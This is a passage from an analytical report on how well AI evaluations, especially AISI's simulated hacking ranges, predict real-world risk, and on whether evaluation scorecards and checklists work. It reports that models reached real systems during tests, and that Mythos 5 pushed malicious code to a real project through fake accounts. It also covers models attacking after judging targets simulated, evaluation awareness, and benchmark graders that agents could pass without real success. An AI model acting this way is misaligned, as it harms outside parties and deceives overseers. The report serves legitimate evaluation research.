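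| Known solvability | The Last Ones has a planted route. Zero Energy doesn't, but a model may still assume that a test has a solution. | Easier | Mix in ranges with no known route, and tell the model so in half the runs |
| Tools | Safeguards off in both. Zero Energy also had no internet access. | Easier than for a customer of the public product, but harder than for an attacker who can go online | Repeat the test with the public product, and with tightly controlled internet access |
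| Time | Runs on The Last Ones stop at a token limit, and the network stays the same throughout | Harder for an attacker with more money, but easier because no administrator changes anything during the attack | Raise the limit in stages, and schedule routine updates during some runs |
| Stakes | Failure costs the attacker nothing and success harms nobody | Easier for a person, who would fear arrest. Unclear for a model, which may act differently if it thinks the target is real. | Vary what the model learns about the target and compare its behaviour |

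No single row is enough to judge how realistic the ranges are. Some conditions help the model, such as having no defenders, while others hinder it, such as having no internet access. Nobody can tell whether these effects cancel out without knowing how large each one is.

### Why a list of limitations isn't enough

If a report says only that its simulated network has no active defenders, readers can guess that real attacks would succeed less often, but not how much less often.

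The newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 60% of its attempts. If a security team were added and had a 2% chance of stopping the model at each of the 32 steps, the model would get past the team in 0.98^32, or about 52%, of attempts, and its success rate would fall to about 31%. If the chance were 10% at each step, the model would get past in only 0.9^32, or about 3%, of attempts, and its success rate would fall to about 2%. The caveat that the test had no security team applies equally to both cases, but a company would prepare very differently for a 31% risk than for a 2% risk.

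The calculation is crude because some steps are much more noticeable than others, and a model might work more quietly if it knew that someone was watching. Real security teams also vary widely in how they respond. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how specialists from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attacked two organisations at the same time, with permission and using the same methods. Staff at one organisation caught the first piece of malicious software and disconnected affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The specialists still gained control of both networks and reached the most sensitive systems.

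Those attackers were people, so the result can't provide the missing number for AI. It does suggest that adding defenders would produce a range of success rates, which a single correction couldn't capture. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that an automated defender cut AI attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. The company has an interest in promoting automated defence, but its figures vary too much for one number to represent them.

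RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In RAND's tests, one model saved time and money by building on the progress of another model that had attacked the same system earlier. Real attackers can benefit in this way, but a range that evaluators reset before every run leaves this advantage out.

Comparing The Last Ones with Zero Energy doesn't isolate the effect of defences either, because AISI also changed the models and removed the planted route. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but can't say precisely how much. To measure the effect of defences, AISI would need to run the same model on two copies of one network that differ only in their defences.

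AISI does plan to do something similar for the router mistake. The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside. If a model succeeded in 90% of runs from inside and 40% from outside, the foothold would have raised its success rate by 50 percentage points on that network. Readers could use that difference to judge how relevant the 90% result is to a company that has kept intruders out.

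Thesis9 also quotes AISI's advice to treat the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable advice about the models' ability on that network, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper could improve their results. But it would be wrong to treat the results as a floor for attacks on real companies, because a good security team could push the success rate well below what AISI measured.

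Measuring every difference would be slow and expensive, and not every decision requires it. Twelve successes against a hardened network give the NCSC reasonable grounds to urge companies to improve their defences, but an insurer that wants to predict how many clients will suffer a break-in needs to know how large the differences are. Evaluators could start with the differences that would change the most decisions, probably beginning with active defenders. The EU's code doesn't require them to measure the differences, only to describe them.

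### When the evaluators' description is wrong

A list of differences between a test and a real attack can include only what the evaluators know about the test. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. If the evaluators had published a list of differences, it would probably have wrongly included the lack of internet access.

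Such mistakes can go unnoticed for months. One of the incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August, having missed it in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts. Evaluators could catch these mistakes sooner by trying to reach an outside address from inside the range before each test and logging all traffic during the test.

In July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access because real attackers would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

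Part of AISI's description was wrong too. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. A failure under those instructions would have been weak evidence of low ability. AISI thinks this belief may also have encouraged the agents to break the rules. It now checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable.

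AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It has since tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Zero Energy tests that followed had no internet access, which made them safer but less like a real attack. That is a good reason to report the change alongside the score.

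### When a model recognises a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This matters for external validity if the model then behaves differently from how it would in deployment. In a hacking test, it might hold back, which would make its ability look too low, or attack more freely because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In separate tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7, but couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had affected the result.

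Anthropic's follow-up to its incidents shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. Anthropic recreated the situation Mythos 5 had faced, this time in an actual simulation, and tested several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure may therefore overestimate how often they would do so against a real target, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it outside the simulation.

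Researchers can investigate by changing what they tell the model about the target. AISI (2026) replayed its July incident in simulation and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The attack rate didn't fall. When researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

The model may have treated real and simulated targets alike, or it may not have believed what AISI told it. Its answers to the separate questions favour the first explanation, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that belief also matters. When Anthropic edited the record of the original incident to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A single sentence about a real person may not be enough to convince it.

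In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full study of the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that can reason its way to the false conclusion that a real target is fake could do the same in deployment. They also built 100 varied scenarios to test for this kind of attack, which support general claims better than replaying one incident would.

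Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower attack rate. Evaluators could compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. An equally low attack rate in both would support the training explanation, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

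These experiments measure whether models choose to attack rather than how well they can, but they provide some evidence for the "stakes" row of the table. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when it had some reason to think the target was real, but in Anthropic's experiments it stopped once the evidence left no doubt. It may therefore have attacked partly because it could doubt that anyone would be hurt. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with the Astra models on Zero Energy.

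### Rating the simulated networks

The ratings below cover AISI's tests on The Last Ones and Zero Energy together. They judge the tests as evidence that a model's success rate shows how often it could take over a real company's network without human help, which is a stronger claim than AISI makes. As in the biology trial, experts have to stand in for the criminals who would use the model.

| Question | Rating | Reason |
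|---|---|---|
| Did users and domain experts help to design the evaluation? | Met, with a substitution | SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI's thanks for the firm's expertise in designing and building its ranges. The NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy. |
| How did the evaluators prompt and elicit the model? | Partly met | AISI reports the number of attempts and the token use, and turning off safeguards suits a claim about determined attackers. But it says that better software around the model or a larger budget could improve the results. |
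| Did they stress-test it on data unlike the usual test set? | Partly met | Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route, and AISI reports its results separately. It is still one small network, with one protection switched off. |
| Did they evaluate a real application? | Partly met | The models carried out whole attacks from start to finish, but on invented companies with no staff and nobody defending them. |
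| Did they identify and discuss differences between test and deployment? | Partly met | AISI names the main differences and says which way several of them push the result. It can't say how much a security team would lower the success rate, because it hasn't yet tested the models against one. |

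## Whether scorecards of this kind work

A scorecard's ratings could mislead as badly as the test scores they are meant to qualify. Nobody appears to have tested whether different raters using the five questions give the same ratings, whether evaluations with better ratings better predict performance in deployment, or whether using the scorecard changes what evaluators do. The evidence therefore has to come from similar instruments in AI and medicine.

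### Do raters agree?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with a team of 29 experts. One expert assessed each benchmark, and a second also assessed 46 of them, chosen at random. The team measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that allows for lucky matches:

κ = (A − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Here A is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and k is the number of possible answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement two people would reach by guessing. The experts' kappa averaged 0.524 over 30 questions. On a four-mark scale like the scorecard's, that would mean agreeing on about 64% of marks. If agreement on one question didn't depend on agreement on the others, two raters would give an evaluation the same five marks about 11% of the time.

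Even 64% agreement would be less impressive than it sounds, because two raters who assigned marks at random in the same proportions would agree 47% of the time. Chance agreement is this high because 32 of the 50 marks given so far to the journalism, agent, medical, coding, biology and cybersecurity evaluations are "partly met".

Reviewers agree more easily when their task is to sort statements. In *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers classified 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation. Their kappa, calculated slightly differently, was at least 0.865. Deciding whether a recommendation concerns design or reporting takes much less judgement than deciding whether a simulated customer is realistic enough.

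Another approach is to make raters settle their differences. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues first had three people score the same benchmark independently, then clarified the guidelines that the raters had interpreted differently. After that, at least two people reviewed each benchmark and had to agree on a final score. This probably produces better scores, but the final scores don't show how often the reviewers disagreed at first. Teams that use the five questions should discuss their marks in the same way, but also publish the original ones. If one rater gives "met" for elicitation and another gives "not met", they may be rating the evaluation against different claims, and readers would want to know that.

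### Reports and practice

The large audits of AI evaluation have mostly examined what evaluators publish, but evaluators may take steps they don't report and may carry out reported steps badly.

Evaluation Cards, the public collection of information about AI tests, covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to repeat the test is missing. The short list of required settings includes the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the maximum length of an answer, plus the plan and limits of the run for agents. The 96.5% figure measures gaps in reporting, not whether the evaluators chose sensible settings.

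The figures on who reports results are closer to practice. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers have no other score to compare it with. That party is often not the developer, as developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold. These groups aren't a random sample, and different settings could explain many of the gaps, so this doesn't mean that half of all published scores are wrong.

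BetterBench audits fewer benchmarks in more detail. It scores 24 benchmarks on 46 practices, with 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each practice. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, had the lowest average, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, averaged 11.0. Developers often reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for repeating the original results. This count measures what developers did, because the practice in question is providing the script. As far as their public materials show, 14 of the 24 neither ran a model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty, but some developers may have made repeat runs without reporting them. The scoring also mixes practice with reporting, since a developer earns 5 points for mentioning a practice without following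 it.

The review of 445 benchmarks found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Papers have to describe their tasks, so this is good evidence of how researchers design benchmarks, at least those published at leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share was similar in the earlier survey by Hutchinson and colleagues, where 31 of 195 papers (16%) reported tests of statistical significance. The two samples cover different kinds of paper, but they show little sign of improvement. More encouragingly, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, but that figure includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

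Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, deliberately scored only how thoroughly evaluators reported their work. They scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, giving each report 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine components. Evaluators who reported that nobody had reviewed their evaluation, and justified this, would get full marks for review. The reports averaged 1.30 for limitations, 0.35 for the access and resources that evaluators had, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how evaluators were chosen and paid. None of the evaluators reported when their findings would become out of date.

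The scorecard's fifth question likewise rates the discussion of differences, so an evaluation can earn "met" even if the differences it describes make the result useless to a particular buyer.

### Does a better rating mean a better forecast?

A direct test would compare each evaluation's scorecard ratings with how well its scores predicted results in deployment. Nobody appears to have done this. A September 2026 study provides a method that researchers could adapt, because it tests validity using models' scores instead of evaluators' descriptions.

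In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings because of formatting problems, then calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would.

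Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often didn't rank models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure different things. Rankings on one reasoning benchmark matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Two high scores that seem to confirm each other may therefore agree because both tests are multiple choice.

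The method can also show that a test is mislabelled. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, but its accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one question, a man and a woman go to the gym together and the model must identify which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

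Desai and colleagues point out that a model's general ability may raise its rank on almost every benchmark, and they didn't remove this effect. Knowledge and reasoning may therefore be easier to tell apart than they appear from the rankings. For safety benchmarks, weak agreement may just mean that a word such as "bias" covers several different things.

Agreement between benchmarks also doesn't establish external validity, since two benchmarks can rank models identically and both be wrong about how the models rank in deployment. But the method would work equally well if one ranking came from deployment. Researchers could rank several letter-sorting models by how many urgent cases each helped a housing office catch, and see which benchmarks predicted that order. With enough comparisons, they could check whether the benchmarks with better scorecard marks made better predictions.

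Researchers would need about 47 evaluations, each with deployment results to compare against, to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.4 between scorecard ratings and predictive accuracy. They would also have to check evaluations of real applications against results from a different organisation or a later period, because an evaluation that measures a deployment trivially predicts that same deployment.

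Medicine has rated studies for much longer than AI research has. Yet according to *Consensus on the definition and assessment of external validity*, a survey of experts on randomised trials, it still has no widely accepted tool for assessing a trial's external validity, probably in large part because the field hasn't agreed on what external validity is.

### Why adding up the marks misleads

Medical researchers, however, have tested what happens when raters add quality items into a total. *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (Jüni et al., 1999) used 25 published quality scales to score 17 trials that compared a newer form of the blood thinner heparin with the standard form for preventing clots after surgery. It scored every trial on every scale and used each scale to divide the trials into high and low quality.

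A doctor who trusted only high-quality trials could have concluded that the newer drug was better or that it wasn't, depending on the scale used to rate the trials. With six scales, only the low-quality trials showed a significant advantage for the newer drug. With seven others, only the high-quality trials did. With the remaining 12, both groups of trials gave similar results.

Total scores were not significantly related to the size of the benefit a trial reported, but one item was. Trials in which the people assessing the outcome knew which drug each patient had received exaggerated the benefit by an average of 35%, with a plausible range of 1% to 57%. A total score hides an important item like this among others that matter less, and each scale weights the items differently.

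The same thing would happen with the five questions. If "met" were worth two points and "partly met" one, the journalism notebooks and the British trial of medical chatbots would both get 5 out of 10. Counting the question about experts and users double would put the notebooks ahead by 7 to 6, while counting the question about real applications double would put the trial ahead by 6 to 5. Neither weighting is obviously wrong, but a reader who wants to know what happens when people use a system should prefer the trial, because it observed real users.

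BetterBench publishes average scores that weight every practice equally. These averages help readers spot a badly maintained benchmark, but Reuel and colleagues warn that their assessment can't establish whether a benchmark suits a specific use. Their later Evaluation Cards have no grades, pass marks or rankings by completeness, which seems better for a tool that readers will use for many purposes.

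### Does a checklist change practice?

The clearest case in AI is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied to ten popular agent benchmarks. The checklist covers whether a task requires the ability being tested, whether the grader correctly recognises success, and how developers report the results. Seven benchmarks had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting.

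The team then used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and learns the contents from the delays. The benchmark counted this attack as successful if the command to pause appeared anywhere in the database's log, even if the database never ran it, so agents could pass by including the command in any request. A second fault let agents reach a forbidden server through a shortcut. The repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

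The checklist worked here because the researchers ran experiments on the faults it pointed to. For the second fault, a checklist item called for an automatic solution to each task, and trial runs showed that agents passed suspiciously often. A developer who ticked "grader checked" without running those trials would have changed nothing. The case has no comparison group, so equally skilled people might have found the faults without a checklist.

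Evidence that scorecards of this kind work is uncommon. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites a finding that about two-thirds of existing responsible AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective in practice. The paper tests its own framework on two real systems and in expert interviews, which is a better start than most but too little to show lasting change.

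Medicine has larger studies, with mixed results. Many journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. A Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 studies of its effect, covering 16,604 trials. Reports were more complete in endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which prevents the people enrolling patients from knowing which treatment comes next. In endorsing journals, 45% of trial reports described it adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. The journals weren't randomly assigned to endorse CONSORT, so those that did may already have had stricter editors or better authors.

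Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised test of ARRIVE, a similar checklist for animal research. Staff at the journal *PLOS ONE* requested a completed checklist for a random half of 1,689 submitted manuscripts. No published paper in either group complied fully. Compliance clearly improved on only one item, the description of how the animals were kept, where it rose from 52% to 74%.

Asking authors to fill in a form therefore seems to achieve little unless someone checks the answers against the work. Even CONSORT's apparent success is in improving how trials are reported. A full description of poor allocation concealment is useful to readers, but it doesn't make the trial's results more reliable.

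### What specialists agree on

A checklist is more likely to change practice if the people who must use it agree with its contents. A Delphi survey tests for agreement by polling experts anonymously more than once, so that they can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Evals-Consensus used this method to poll 121 evaluation specialists in two rounds. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the project's preregistered plan and its participants from policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. In June, Evals-Consensus published guidance on how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) takes the signatures on an accompanying public statement as a sign of support across these sectors.

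David Manheim, who helped lead the project, argues that the field already accepts most of the better practices in principle. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* attributes the differences between existing checklists partly to the different needs of the groups involved. Laboratories use some benchmarks to improve their models, which makes those benchmarks poor evidence of what the models can do. Auditors may need secret tests so that developers can't train for them, but secrecy leaves the public and policymakers with less to examine.

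Evaluation Cards interviewed 12 people and found a similar split. Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy specialists wanted to know whether they could repeat a result. But it was mainly the policy specialists who worried about missing background information, and all of them wanted to know who had reported a score. In Staufer and colleagues' ten interviews, evaluators wanted standard timetables because companies' release schedules put pressure on testing time. Policymakers tended to read evaluation reports only for the main points.

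Governments haven't settled the format either. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the NAAIMES network haven't reached consensus on how flexible a reporting template should be. A short common core with optional additions would suit these groups better than one long form. The five questions could be that core for external validity, but a laboratory engineer would also need the exact settings, and a minister would need a plain statement of which conclusions the result supports.

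### Objections to checklists

Checklists encourage box-ticking. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could raise a BetterBench score by concentrating on the easy items, but reply that the benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That is true of items such as a contact address or a working script, but less true of external validity, where a company could invite one expert to a meeting, publish a paragraph of limitations and use the resulting marks to advertise a weak test. Raters can make this harder by writing a reason beside each mark. They should also be independent of the company, which has the most to gain from a generous "partly met".

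The burden on small evaluators is a more serious problem. Involving experts costs money and requires contacts, so BetterBench warns that strict standards could exclude less well-funded institutions and underrepresented communities. Staufer and colleagues add that thorough reporting takes time from the evaluation. Software can do some of the work. Evaluation Cards draw on existing records, partly because evaluators have rarely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand. The reader can also do the rating, as the housing office would, so a small team needs to publish only its settings, the source of its data and the main differences from deployment. The team would still need money for a panel of experts or a field trial. If it honestly reports "not met" on real applications, that should count as a limit on its claim, and a funder who needs a stronger claim should pay for the testing required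 to support it.

For dangerous capabilities, full disclosure could do harm. A detailed account of how evaluators drew out a model's hacking ability might help an attacker do the same, and published questions may end up in training data. The UK AI Security Institute recognises that openness risks helping others reproduce concerning capabilities. But much of what a rater needs is harmless. A laboratory can say who wrote a virology test, how many attempts the model had and whether its safeguards were on without revealing any questions. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting the rest, as companies do with commercial secrets. An outside reviewer could read the full version and publish the marks with reasons. The public would then have to trust the reviewer, who depends on the laboratory for access. Only 2 of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined call for reports to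 state what access evaluators had.

The last objection is that improving external validity can damage internal validity. Realistic tests are often harder to repeat, and a scorecard that rewards realism could encourage evaluators to give up too much control. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, used live websites for some of its tasks. Later changes to those sites broke 13 of 46 tasks in the web-browser section and made one leading agent's score there 28 percentage points too low. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the test environment when a benchmark is released, but a frozen website gradually becomes less like the ones people use.

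Evaluators can keep a frozen version for comparing models and test a smaller live sample for changes that matter in deployment. Raters should also check internal validity first, because none of the five questions would catch a broken grader. In τ-Bench Airline, 38% of the tasks are impossible, and the grader counts them as solved if the bookings stay unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. An evaluator could find this flaw in minutes by submitting empty answers, and should fix it before rating how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones.
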